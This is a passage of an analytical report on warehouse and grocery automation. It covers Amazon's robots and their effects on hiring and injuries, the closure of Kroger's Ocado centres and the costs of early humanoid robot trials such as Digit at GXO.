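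A robot called Hercules, a newer version of Kiva's cart, carries the pods to employees at fixed stations. Amazon has thousands of these carts at each site. Before the company had carts, employees walked 10 to 20 miles a day along the aisles, according to *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024).

Picking is the reverse of stowing. When the order comes in, software chooses a pod that contains the book and sends a cart to fetch it. At the newer stations in Kent, a projector lights up the part of the pod that holds the book. An employee takes out the book and puts it in a crate, which goes to the packing area.

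Machines do more of the packing when an order contains only one item. One type of machine measures the item and wraps it in the right amount of material. When an order contains several items, an employee packs them together, while software suggests a box size and a dispenser supplies the tape.

Robotic arms do some of the sorting. An arm called Robin uses eight suction cups to lift parcels off a conveyor and put them on small carts. It has to choose which parcel to pick from an overlapping pile and where to grip it. Engineers first wrote rules for this, and later trained a model on records of real grasps. The model succeeded 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% for the best set of rules. InternetUA reports that this improvement prevented about 16,500 failed grasps over a little more than a million attempts.

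Another arm, Cardinal, reads the label on each parcel and places the parcel in a tall cart. A mobile robot called Proteus then takes the cart to the loading dock, where people load the truck. Proteus can drive among people because it detects and avoids obstacles, whereas Hercules has to stay in a restricted area. Not every site has all these machines, and in Kent employees still take the packages to the dock themselves.

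The truck goes to a delivery station, sometimes via a sorting centre. Delivery stations, the last stop before the customer's door, remain mostly manual, according to GeekWire. Workers there often sort the parcels by hand, load them into bags and set them out for the drivers.

Robots do most of the carrying inside Amazon's warehouses, while people still do most of the handling. Robots and people already split the work this way in 2014, when Autor wrote about Kiva's robots, although robotic arms have since taken over some of the sorting.

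### A building arranged for carts

Amazon adapted the building to make the carts' task easy. Hercules tracks its position by reading a grid of coded markers on the floor. It works in a fenced area that only specialists may enter, while other employees stand at stations around the edge. In Kent, the storage area covers four floors. Employees called amnesty floor monitors go in to restart carts and clear obstructions. "Amnesty" is Amazon's word for stock that has fallen on the floor.

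The engineers also designed the carts to suit the building. Hercules is about 20 centimetres high, while its predecessor was 30, so there is more room for goods. It has half as many parts as its predecessor and can lift about 567 kilograms. Huxiu reports that Amazon installed it at six European sites within three months in 2017. A company can expand this quickly when every site has the same floor, markers and shelves.

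Central software plans the robots' routes. Amazon has added an AI model called DeepFleet to coordinate the traffic and expected it to improve the robots' travel times by 10%, according to The Robot Report. This is a useful but small improvement to an existing system, and it doesn't take over any task from a person.

Arranging a warehouse for one machine can make it harder to use another there. Pods sway as the carts carry them, so Amazon stretched elastic bands across the compartments to keep goods from falling out. Employees can pull the bands aside, but they are a serious obstacle for a robotic arm because they partly hide the contents from its cameras and catch on items it tries to insert. The shelves also have fabric walls and a raised front lip, which rule out many of the camera angles and arm positions that robots use in laboratory demonstrations on an open table.

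### How Vulcan's sense of touch works

Vulcan is Amazon's attempt to automate stowing and picking at the pods. The company announced it in May 2025 and assigned it to the top rows, about 8 feet up, where employees need a stepladder, and the lowest rows, where they have to crouch. Vulcan can handle about 75% of the item types Amazon stores. The name covers two different machines, one that picks using a camera and a suction cup and one that stows and depends much more on touch.

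Before stowing, a person checks each item for damage, removes anything unsuitable, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person can supply three robots. The items wait in a rack with 32 slots until a pod arrives. Cameras photograph the pod, and neural networks estimate what lies behind the elastic bands and how much room the robot could make in each compartment. Software then matches an item to a compartment, weighing the time it would save against the risk of failure.

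A separate machine hooks the bands out of the way. The main arm holds the book between two paddles, each with a small conveyor belt on its inner face. It also has a thin aluminium plank, which it slides into the compartment to push the other goods aside.

The robot's sense of touch comes from a force sensor at the base of the plank, which measures how hard the plank is pressing and twisting in every direction. A controller uses these measurements to correct the motion 500 times a second. Resistance builds gradually when the plank meets a T-shirt, which gives way, but rises at once when it meets a heavy box, and the controller then limits the push before it does damage. The distance the plank has moved gives the width of the gap.

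If the gap is too narrow for the book, the robot puts the book back in the rack to try again. If the gap is wide enough, the belts feed the book in. Unlike a scripted welding arm, the robot then checks for failure. If the belts stall or the paddles stay held apart, the book has probably hit something, and the belts run backwards to retrieve it.

Hudson and colleagues tested the stowing robot in a working warehouse and had people label the results of 100,000 attempts:

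| Result | All attempts | Inserted into free space | Robot had to make space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item kept in the gripper and returned | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Item dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

The robot did much worse when it had to move other things first. About two-thirds of its failures only lost time, roughly 19 seconds on average, because the robot still had the item and could try again. It damaged items in only 0.24% of attempts, but the same rate across all of Amazon's 14 billion stows a year would damage about 34 million items. Books are a particular problem because their pages catch on neighbouring objects and fold back.

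In March 2025 each robot stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person on the same floor. One person fed three robots, so an hour of that person's work led to 672 stowed items, 2.8 times as many as an hour of stowing by hand. The actual labour saving is smaller, because employees also have to repair the robots, stow the items the robots can't take and pick up what they drop. At the trial's rates, each robot would drop about ten items an hour.

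Amazon's engineers designed the system to handle 300 items an hour and run for more than 20 hours a day. In a separate test, a model trained to predict which attempts would fail raised the stowing rate by about 7%. The engineers also estimated that people would work 4.5% faster if robots handled the top rows, because nobody would have to fetch a ladder.

Picking has proved less reliable. Between January and March 2025, Vulcan successfully picked 4,690 of the 5,157 items it attempted, or 90.9%, according to Huxiu. It did not attempt about 19.4% of requests because its software could not find a workable plan, and these went to people. If both figures cover the same requests, Vulcan completed about 73% of them and left the rest to people.

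Each request that Vulcan can't complete also adds a trip, and perhaps congestion, because a cart has to carry the pod from the robot's station to a person. Even so, a warehouse can handle such failures more easily than a home can, because a trained employee is a short drive away for the cart and the customer never finds out. If a household robot failed with a quarter of the washing-up, the person who had paid to avoid that work would have to do it.

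Vulcan was in full operation only in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg when *Amazon's Vulcan robot uses force sensing to stow items* (Oitzman, 2025) was published. Amazon plans wider use in 2027 and expects to more than double its total number of robotic arms during 2026. It has only a few thousand arms, so twice as many would still be a small number for a company that stows items 14 billion times a year.

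### Shreveport, Blue Jay and a larger AI model

Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which opened in October 2024, was the first to combine eight of its robotic systems. Its storage system, Sequoia, holds 30 million products in crates, and mobile robots bring the crates to employees at a height between mid-thigh and mid-chest. A robotic arm called Sparrow moves individual products from one crate to another. Oitzman notes that in 2025 Sparrow could pick only from the top layer. Sparrow's job is still simpler than Vulcan's, because it can reach into the crates from above and there are no elastic bands.

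Amazon estimated that the technology would raise productivity by 25% at its newest buildings. If that means output per hour of work, each package would need 20% less labour. According to internal documents that The New York Times published in October 2025, Shreveport had a quarter fewer workers than it would have needed without automation, and Amazon expected the gap to grow to about half as more robots arrived. Both figures compare Shreveport with a hypothetical site without robots, so they don't show how many people lost their jobs.

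In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms at one station. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) described it as a way to reduce repetitive work. On 25 February 2026, less than five months later, Amazon added a note to the same page saying it was no longer using Blue Jay in its operations.

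People familiar with the project blamed the warehouse's design for the cancellation, according to TechSpot's *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*. Amazon had designed Blue Jay for a type of same-day warehouse in which all the automation forms one large structure, which left little room to rearrange the hardware. The company moved several staff to other robotics programmes and said it would reuse the technology. Blue Jay's failure suggests that once a company has built a warehouse around one set of machines, changing any of them can be expensive. Simon's idea of simplifying the environment tends to hide this drawback of controlled settings.

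More general AI might make such changes cheaper, and Amazon is developing it. In June 2026 it unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). In December it unveiled FAR-1, a robotics model with 62 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. FAR-1 beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on certain visual tasks in Amazon's own evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026).

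Better vision would help with stowing, since some of Vulcan's failures began when its cameras misjudged the space in a compartment. But a visual test can't show whether an arm will get a soft toy past an elastic band. Amazon's staffing depends on the share of items that robots handle without help, and a score on images is only indirect evidence of that share.

### Hiring avoided and jobs cut

The New York Times also reported the robotics team's company-wide goals. According to the documents, automation would let Amazon avoid hiring about 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item. The number of avoided hires would reach 600,000 by 2033, assuming Amazon was selling twice as many products by then. The team eventually wanted to automate about 75% of operations. Amazon replied that the documents reflected only one team's view (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon's layoffs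 and leaked AI plans beg the question*).

Robots can reduce hiring without eliminating existing jobs. Suppose robots raise output per worker by 60% in a hypothetical warehouse with 1,000 employees. If orders double, the warehouse needs 1,250 people. It hires 250 instead of the 1,000 it would have hired without robots, and dismisses nobody. If orders rise by only 20%, it needs 750 people, and 250 jobs disappear. With the same robots, employment rises only if orders grow by more than 60%.

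Even in the second case, the warehouse might not have to dismiss anyone. Amazon's warehouse workers leave so quickly that some teams at the company once warned it could run out of people to hire. A manager could get down to 750 by not replacing those who leave. German factories adjusted to robots in much the same way, by hiring fewer young people. The people who lose out are applicants who never get an offer, so they are hard to identify and layoff counts don't include them.

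The figure of 600,000 also depends on a sales forecast that may be wrong. If Amazon sells less than it expected, it will avoid fewer hires, but workers will be no better off. If robots increase orders by making delivery cheaper or faster, some of the avoided hires are for jobs that would never have existed without the robots.

At a site that handles a million items a day, as Kent can, a saving of 30 cents an item comes to $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year, which gives Amazon a strong reason to buy robots. But 30 cents is only 1.5% of the price of a $20 item. Even if Amazon passed the whole saving on to customers, sales would probably not rise by much, and the productivity effect would be weak. Faster delivery could increase orders more, but some of the extra orders would come from competitors, whose workers would then have less to do.

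Del Rey asked Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics whether a typical warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as Vulcan took on more work. Brady insisted that it would have at least as many. He argued that Amazon would process more orders and would need people to handle exceptions and maintain the machines. That is possible only if work at the site grows at least as fast as output per worker. In the example above, orders would have to rise by 60%.

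Past staffing figures give Brady limited support. The Wall Street Journal found in 2025 that Amazon had fewer employees per facility than at any time in the previous 16 years. This is partly because Amazon has opened many small delivery stations, which lower the average even if nothing changes in the large warehouses. The newspaper also calculated that the number of packages Amazon delivers itself per employee had risen from about 175 in 2015 to about 3,870. That increase exaggerates the effect of robots even more, because Amazon relied mostly on other carriers in 2015 and has since built its own delivery network.

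The Kent site has about 3,500 employees and can handle more than a million items a day, or roughly 290 per employee. This is a single figure for the building's capacity, and it doesn't show how many people the site would need without its carts. A fair test of the robots' effect would compare hours worked with items shipped in the same warehouses before and after the robots arrived.

Amazon announced record seasonal hiring for Christmas 2026, in a year when it also planned to more than double its robotic arms. A robot bought only for the Christmas rush would stand idle for most of the year, while Amazon pays temporary workers only for the season. Automation could therefore reduce the permanent workforce for years before it reduced the seasonal one, so record Christmas hiring is weak evidence that robots aren't replacing anyone.

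### Automating the delivery station

In August 2026, Business Insider described an internal Amazon plan called Project Tetromino, which would fully automate some delivery stations. These stations would process packages about 2.5 times as fast as the current design. Amazon would spend $103 million on a pilot site in 2028 and about $85 million on each of five more in 2029, then add ten more in 2030, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations* (2026).

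Amazon told GeekWire that the details were "inaccurate and don't reflect our current plans", and called the project one of many early ideas it regularly evaluates. Business Insider reported that the technology might come from Boxbot, a Californian company whose conveyors and storage trays put packages in the right order for loading a van. Boxbot's chief executive would not discuss specific customers.

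The plan's economics depend heavily on the claimed speed. Suppose an ordinary delivery station has 200 employees who each cost $50,000 a year. An $85 million site that replaced two and a half such stations and needed no staff would save $25 million a year in wages and repay its cost in about three and a half years. If the site needed half the staff of the stations it replaced, repayment would take nearly seven years. If it were no faster than an ordinary station and needed half that station's staff, repayment would take 17 years, and Amazon would have little reason to build it. These sums leave out power, repairs and the cost of an ordinary building.

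Amazon owns both its large warehouses and its delivery stations, and both are equally controlled settings. Yet after more than a decade of investment in robots, the warehouses are full of them while the delivery stations are mostly manual. Control over the building may be necessary for this kind of automation, but it is clearly not enough. Large warehouses also have enough volume to repay expensive equipment, whereas automating a smaller delivery station would save less in wages.

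### What happened to injuries

Robots can also change the jobs that remain. When Kiva's carts ended the long walks between shelves, Amazon expected its employees to pick more items an hour. Some were glad to stop walking, Del Rey writes, but they now repeated the same reaching and lifting motions more often, which can strain muscles and joints.

Amazon and its critics disagree about whether robots have made its warehouses safer. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, used data for 2017 to 2020 to argue that Amazon's robotic warehouses had higher injury rates than its other warehouses. Amazon called such findings flawed and out of date. It told Del Rey that injuries at its robotic sites were 8.5% lower in 2023 than at sites without automation. InternetUA reports that Amazon also says its global rate of recorded incidents has fallen by 43% since 2019, and its rate of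 injuries that cause people to miss work by 70%. The last two figures cover all of Amazon's sites, so they don't isolate the effect of robots.

A study in the journal *ILR Review* by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran suggests why the two sides can reach different answers. It compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were 40% lower at the robotic sites, while minor injuries were 77% higher.

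Because severe injuries fell and minor ones rose, the change in the total depends on how many of each a warehouse had before. A warehouse that used to have 40 severe injuries and 20 minor ones a year would now have 24 severe and about 35 minor, so the total would barely change. If it had started with more minor injuries than severe ones, the total would have risen, even though fewer people were badly hurt. Both Amazon and the unions have relied on a single injury rate, which can't show that the two kinds of injury changed in opposite directions.

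Amazon didn't choose at random where to put its robots, which also weakens comparisons between warehouses. The carts suit sites that handle small goods better than sites that handle furniture, and lifting furniture is more dangerous whether or not a site has robots. Researchers have to account for such differences before they can attribute the fall in severe injuries to robots.

The pattern fits how the work has changed. Robotic carts and arms carry heavy loads and cover long distances, so employees stand at a station and make small movements at a faster pace. Vulcan should also reduce climbing and crouching, but it would leave people with more quick, repetitive work at waist height. Whether that causes more strain will depend largely on how many items an hour Amazon expects them to handle.

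## Kroger's automated grocery packing centres

Kroger, one of the largest supermarket chains in the United States, moved part of its online grocery business into buildings designed around robots. Its supplier was Ocado Group, a British company that sells the machinery and software and owns half of an online supermarket that uses them. Kroger had eight of these centres until January 2026, when it closed three. The centres were about as controlled as a workplace can be, which makes them a good test of whether a controlled setting is enough to make robots profitable.

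### Bins, robots and arms

An Ocado centre stores groceries in plastic bins, in tall stacks with no aisles between them. A grid of metal tracks covers the top of the stacks. Wheeled robots drive along the tracks, stop over a stack, lower a gripper and pull up the top bin. If the right bin is further down, robots first move the bins above it to other stacks. Popular products tend to stay near the top because robots keep fetching and returning them.

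The robots take the bins to picking stations, where a person moves the items into the customer's crate. Other employees unload trucks, fill the bins and repair the machines. The robots on the grid need to recognise very little, because the tracks fix where they can go and a bin has the same shape whatever it holds.

Picking the groceries out of the bins is harder to automate. Ocado does it with On-Grid Robotic Pick, a robotic arm that stands on the grid and moves items from a storage bin to a customer's crate. The arm reaches in from above, as Amazon's Sparrow does. If the arm can't handle a product, a robot can take the bin to a person.

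The arms have improved quickly. They did 30% of the picking at Ocado's centre in Luton at the end of 2024 (Ocado Group, 2025) and almost 40% by the middle of 2025 (Ocado Group, *Half year results for the 26 weeks ended 1st June 2025*, 2025). Ocado Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) puts the share at about 50% in the most advanced centre. The average across all centres must be lower, because only 14 of the 23 had arms by July 2026 (Ocado Group, *Half Year Results 2026*, 2026).

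Many of the goods that people still pick are probably hard for any robotic gripper to handle. Suction works well on a tin or a carton but badly on a net of oranges, which lets the air through. A heavy bottle can swing loose, and a grip firm enough to lift a bag of salad may crush it. Ocado's British supermarket sells about 46,000 products, so even a small share of awkward ones amounts to many products.

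Picking is only one of the jobs in the building, so robotic arms that do half the picking remove less than half the labour. Luton handled 269 items per hour of labour in 2024 and reached a record of 318 in 2025. For a typical order of 44 items, that cut the labour from about 9.8 minutes to 8.3.

### What Kroger built and closed

In 2018 Kroger and Ocado agreed to build the equivalent of 20 centres, according to AJ Bell's *Ocado to receive $350 million payment from Kroger for CFC closures*. Kroger had eight by 2025. That September its managers told investors they were reviewing the technology, and on 18 November they announced that they would close the centres in Frederick, Maryland, Pleasant Prairie, Wisconsin, and Groveland, Florida.

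Five centres remain, near Atlanta, Dallas, Denver and Detroit, and in Monroe, Ohio. Kroger said it would monitor their performance, according to FOX 21's *Kroger closing automated fulfillment centers as it tries to make delivery faster*. Kroger also cancelled a centre planned for Charlotte, North Carolina.

According to Chain Store Age, Kroger expected a charge of about $2.6 billion, which it attributed to the closures and to the automated network "not meeting financial expectations". Charges like this are normally mostly write-downs of existing assets rather than new spending. Kroger also had to compensate Ocado for lost fees. Ocado first expected more than $250 million (Ocado Group, 2025), but on 5 December it announced a payment of $350 million, which also covered the cancelled centre in Charlotte (Ocado Group, 2025).

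Closing the three centres reduced Ocado's fees by about $50 million a year, so Kroger paid the equivalent of seven years' fees to get out of them and the Charlotte project. It presumably expected to lose more by keeping the buildings open. Kroger (2025) forecast that its changes to online shopping would add about $400 million to operating profit in 2026. Those changes also gave delivery companies such as Instacart and DoorDash a larger role, so the forecast doesn't show how much the three centres had been losing.

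Kroger's online business kept growing after the closures. In the quarter it reported on 3 December 2026, adjusted online sales rose 16%, while sales at established stores, excluding fuel, rose only 0.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kroger Q3 2026* (2026). Online profitability improved too. The shortage of orders at the closed centres therefore doesn't mean Americans had lost interest in buying groceries online.

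Ocado's revenue rose 54% in the first half of 2026, but only 1% without the effects of the closures by Kroger and Sobeys, a Canadian chain. Kroger has delayed its next centre, in Phoenix, by two years, according to Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026). In mid-2025 Ocado expected its customers to have about 150 modules (its unit of capacity) by the end of 2027. It now expects 125 to 130, or slightly more.

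### The cost of a half-empty centre

Ocado charges for the capacity it installs, so a retailer pays much the same fee whether its robots are busy or idle. The lost fees of $50 million come to about $17 million a year for each closed centre. The retailer also pays for the building, the permanent staff and its own share of the equipment.

Suppose these fixed costs, including the $17 million fee, come to $30 million a year, and the retailer plans for 3 million orders. Each order of 44 items takes 11 minutes of labour, roughly the average at Ocado's British centres, and labour costs $24 an hour. An employee in an ordinary shop might need 40 minutes to collect the same items from the shelves, which would cost $16.

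| Illustrative case | Orders a year | Fixed cost per order | Labour per order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at planned volume | 3 million | $10.00 | $4.40 | $14.40 |
| Centre at three-quarters | 2.25 million | $13.33 | $4.40 | $17.73 |
| Centre at half | 1.5 million | $20.00 | $4.40 | $24.40 |
| Employee picking in a shop | Any | None | $16.00 | $16.00 |

The robots work equally well in all three versions of the centre. At its planned volume, the centre is cheaper than the shop, but at half that volume it costs about 50% more. It breaks even at roughly 2.6 million orders, or 86% of the planned volume.

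The real gap could be larger or smaller. Ocado attributes part of its rising productivity to busier centres, so a half-empty centre would probably need more than 11 minutes of labour per order. But Ocado's figure covers all the variable labour in the building, while the shop figure leaves out stacking the shelves. Shop picking also stops being cheap when there are so many orders that pickers get in each other's way or empty the shelves before other customers reach them.

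One advantage of a shop is that the retailer already owns it and has paid for the lights, shelves and stock. If online orders fall by half, the retailer can schedule fewer hours of picking. Kroger has more than 2,000 supermarkets, many of them much closer to its customers than a large packing centre can be. Customers can also collect their orders there, which saves the cost of a driver.

### Why the British centres are busier

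Ocado Retail, the British online supermarket that Ocado Group and Marks & Spencer jointly own, used an average of 93% of its centres' designed capacity in 2025, and 98% in November. It handled 554,000 orders a week in the first half of 2026, 12.8% more than a year earlier, according to Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026). In the illustrative example, a centre that is 93% full would cost slightly less per order than a shop.

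One reason is that Ocado Retail has no shops, so every order goes through a centre. Kroger could send an online order to either a centre or a nearby shop, and each order a shop handled left the robots with less to do. Ocado Retail has also been trading for 25 years in a small, densely populated country, where about 12% of grocery spending was online in 2025. It could add centres as its orders grew, while Kroger put centres in places where it still had to find many of its customers.

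Density also helps with delivery. An Ocado Retail van makes 21.5 deliveries in an eight-hour shift, or one every 22 minutes, which is about twice the 11 minutes of labour an order takes in the packing centre. Even if robots did all the work in the packing centre, about two-thirds of the labour per order would remain, on public roads and at people's front doors.

The British operation has also had expensive failures. Ocado Retail pays £34 million a year for capacity in a Hatfield centre that it has closed. High volume keeps its robots busy, but the business has taken a long time to become profitable. In the first half of 2026 it made £12 million before tax and some one-off items, less than 1% of its revenue, after losing £17 million in the same period of 2025.

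Growth has also protected jobs in the British centres. Between 2024 and 2025, the items they handled per hour of labour rose by 7.9%, to 245, and the items Ocado picked for its British customers rose by 8.5%. These figures imply that total hours of work hardly changed. They don't isolate the robots' effect on jobs, since some of the extra orders would have come anyway and others probably came from rival supermarkets.

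### Did the robots fail?

Ocado says the closed Kroger sites mostly handled low volumes. It also admits that several of its early centres had problems with location and network planning, which left them emptier than its customers had expected. Ocado has an interest in blaming the locations rather than the machines, but other evidence supports its account.

Kroger kept five centres that use the same system and has ordered extra capacity for one of them. Ocado says newer equipment will allow the Detroit centre to handle 50% more than its original design. Sobeys closed one of its three Canadian centres, in Calgary, and Ocado again gave low demand as the main reason, saying online grocery shopping in Alberta was growing more slowly than expected. The British centres are nearly full and deliver 99% of items as promised, which suggests that the robots were not the main problem.

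The technology may still have contributed to the closures. Ocado had only 92 picking arms worldwide at the end of 2024, so people probably did most of the picking at the closed centres for most of the time they were open. Better automation might have lowered the centres' costs. Neither company has given enough detail to show how many orders the three sites handled or how often their machines broke down.

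Whether a centre breaks even also depends on the price of its robots. If the centre in the illustrative example had fixed costs of $15 million instead of $30 million, it would break even at about 43% of its planned volume, so it could run half empty without losing money. The Kroger centres may have failed because the robots were too expensive for the number of orders available, even if they worked as designed. A cheaper machine that works less well can be the better purchase in a place with few customers.

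Ocado has changed what it sells in response. In July 2026 it announced a centre for an unnamed European retailer, which plans to move its existing online orders there so that the centre opens at just over half its designed capacity (Ocado Group, 2026). This reduces the risk of building a centre before finding enough customers, although the illustrative centre would still lose money at that volume. Ocado is also developing a smaller system that fits inside a shop, for orders that customers collect or want quickly. Kroger plans to test similar automation in areas with many orders. The robots would still work in a controlled space, but in a shop that already has stock and customers.

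Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B* cites a *USA Today* report that the closures would put more than 1,000 people out of work. But packing the same orders in shops takes more labour. In the illustrative example, 1.5 million orders need 275,000 hours of work in a centre and a million hours in shops, a difference of about 360 full-time jobs. Kroger's own employees won't necessarily get that work, since the company now relies more on delivery platforms, whose shoppers are often self-employed.

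## Humanoid robots on trial in factories and warehouses

Kroger paid for buildings designed around machines and then closed three of them. Makers of humanoid robots instead offer machines meant to fit into buildings designed for people. If they do, a warehouse could automate a job without new tracks, fixtures or shelving, and a failed trial would cost little more than the robot. The best-documented trials have involved eight robots or fewer, and the companies running them rarely publish enough to show whether the robots save labour.

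### The case for a human shape

Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), gives the usual argument for humanoid robots in IFR's *Humanoid Robots*. Our surroundings suit the human body, so factories and service firms would welcome a quick helper that can do anything. In a warehouse, people can walk down the aisles, reach the shelves and lift the plastic crates (totes). A robot of about human size could use all of them, and its buyer would avoid much of the engineering that makes a welding cell so expensive.

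A humanoid might also do several jobs. If a site needs totes moved for three hours a day and parts fed into a press for four, neither job would keep a dedicated machine busy, but a humanoid that did both would work for seven hours. Its maker could sell the same model to thousands of customers, which should bring down the price.

No humanoid robot yet moves by itself among dozens of different workstations, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). The French site argues that humanoids make economic sense only where a task is too irregular or short-lived to justify rebuilding the production line. For a regular, long-running task, a fixed arm is usually faster, more reliable and easier to maintain.

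### Balance, batteries, hands and fences

A two-legged robot has to balance even when standing still, and it may fall over if it loses power. This is a safety problem in factories, because the normal way to make a robot arm safe in an emergency is to cut its power. Companies therefore tend to keep humanoids away from staff, as Burnstein said GXO does. But a humanoid that needs its own fenced area loses part of its advantage, because the operator still has to rearrange the site.

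Batteries limit how long a humanoid can work and how much it can carry. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, is about 175 centimetres tall and lifts up to 16 kilograms. The Robot Report lists the current model's operating time as 16 hours, and GeekWire as up to 20 hours a day. A robot arm on mains power can run all day and lift far more.

Hands may be the hardest part of a humanoid robot to build. A hand with separate fingers needs many small motors, gears and cables, packed into the part that takes the most wear. Most industrial trials avoid the problem by giving the robot objects, such as totes, that it can hold with a simple gripper.

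Some makers have replaced legs with wheels on robots for factory work, because factory floors are flat. In January 2026, the Chinese company Galbot launched a wheeled robot with two arms for heavy loads, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The industry still calls such machines humanoids, even though they can't climb steps.

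### Digit at GXO

GXO, a logistics company that runs warehouses for other firms, has the longest-running commercial deployment of a humanoid in the United States. It began a pilot with Agility's humanoid, Digit, in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024. At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, wheeled robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor. Agility's software controls when the machines hand over each tote, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

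Digit moves totes between two machines that were already in the building. The totes come in standard sizes and arrive at a known place, and the robot doesn't have to handle the products inside. People would otherwise do this work, but it needs little of the adaptability that is supposed to justify the robot's human shape.

GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at the Flowery Branch site. Agility listed three robots there on slides it published in October 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Neither company has published how many hours the robots worked there, how many totes each one moved per hour or what share of tasks needed a person's help. Agility claims about 98% accuracy "while on-task", which excludes time when the robot had stopped.

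By a rough calculation, a person moving one tote every 20 seconds would move 100,000 in about 556 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. Digit reached that total by the end of 2025, within about a year and a half of the contract being signed. The robots have therefore replaced very little labour so far. The total isn't a measure of how fast they can work, because they may have spent much of that time waiting for totes. GXO was still giving the same figure in October 2026, so it isn't clear how much Digit has done this year.

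Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers, about 16 years' work for one robot on two shifts. Its count of nine customer sites includes some where the customer has committed to using Digit but may not have many robots yet. The German parts maker Schaeffler said in July 2026 that three Digits worked in its American plants, while Agility's slides listed eight. Toyota's Canadian factories had contracted for seven and were installing three in April. Amazon has invested in Agility and completed several pilots, but Agility would only tell GeekWire that it looks forward to working with Amazon again when its next model arrives.

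### What an hour of Digit costs

Agility had to publish its accounts before it became a listed company in November 2026 by merging with a shell company. Crowe (2026) reported in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that the company had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. The merger valued it at $2.5 billion, about 1,400 times its 2025 sales.

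Most of those sales, about $1.1 million, were to related parties, chiefly an investor who bought five robots for roughly $210,000 each, according to Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*. In the first half of 2026 Agility sold no robots and had revenue of only $174,362. At the monthly price it plans to charge for its next model, that would pay for between three and four robots.

The next model, Digit 5, will lift about 23 kilograms, and Agility intends it to work beside people without barriers. Customers will be able to rent one for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 installation fee, or buy one for about $200,000 plus yearly charges. Jonathan Hurst, an Agility co-founder, has said the rental price should be comparable to the cost of human labour, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026).

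Whether it is comparable depends on how many hours the robot works. Sankar, who invests in logistics companies, puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour. He calculates that Digit matches this at about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts. His sum assumes that Digit does as much in an hour as a person does. Agility hasn't published figures that would show whether this is true, so the table adds a robot that works at half a person's speed:

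| Use of the robot | Hours a month | Rent per hour of human work replaced, at full speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift, five days a week | 173 | $49 | $98 |
| Two shifts, five days a week | 347 | $25 | $49 |
| 20 hours a day, every day | 600 | $14 | $28 |

At half speed, Digit would barely match a person on cost even if it worked 20 hours a day all month. These figures leave out the installation fee and the wages of anyone who helps the robot when it gets stuck. A warehouse that runs one shift, or is quiet for part of the year, would pay about twice as much for the robot as for a person. The Kroger centres had the same problem with fixed fees, but a company using a humanoid can at least return it when the contract ends.

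Agility could lower the price of its Digit robot if it built more of them. It estimates that the parts for each one cost about $150,000 now, and would cost $75,000 if it built 1,000 a year and $30,000 if it built 10,000. With parts at $30,000, it could charge much less and still make money, and warehouses that run one shift might become customers. But to reach that volume, it first has to find enough buyers at the current price.

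Agility's main evidence of demand is an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 Digit 5 robots over three years. The order comes from an unnamed customer, which Nexithon identifies as a related party. It depends on Agility meeting technical milestones, and the customer receives rights to buy Agility's shares as the robots enter service. Agility had built only about ten Digit 5s by November 2026, and plans to supply selected customers in the first half of 2027. The order shows that the customer expects the robots to be useful, but its terms reduce the customer's losses if they are not.

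### GXO's return on investment

GXO has more reason than Agility to be frank about the results. According to Nexithon, GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, told Forbes that the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected to wait a couple of years for one. GXO will still use Digit at two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027. It may want to learn how to use humanoids before its competitors do, even if the current robots lose money.

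GXO is also testing robots from competing suppliers. In November 2026 it and Apptronik, a Texan company, announced that they might introduce up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that this depends on trials beginning in 2027. The robots will have to meet agreed targets for productivity and safety in jobs such as picking, packing and moving cases, and the first would enter regular service in late 2027. GXO also has an agreement with Reflex Robotics, so it can compare three suppliers before committing to any of them.

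GXO employs about 150,000 people. If it took all 1,000 Apollos, and each did one person's work on each of two shifts, they would do the work of about 2,000 people, or a little over 1% of its workforce. That would be far larger than any humanoid trial so far, but GXO would still need almost as many people.

### Figure's robots at BMW

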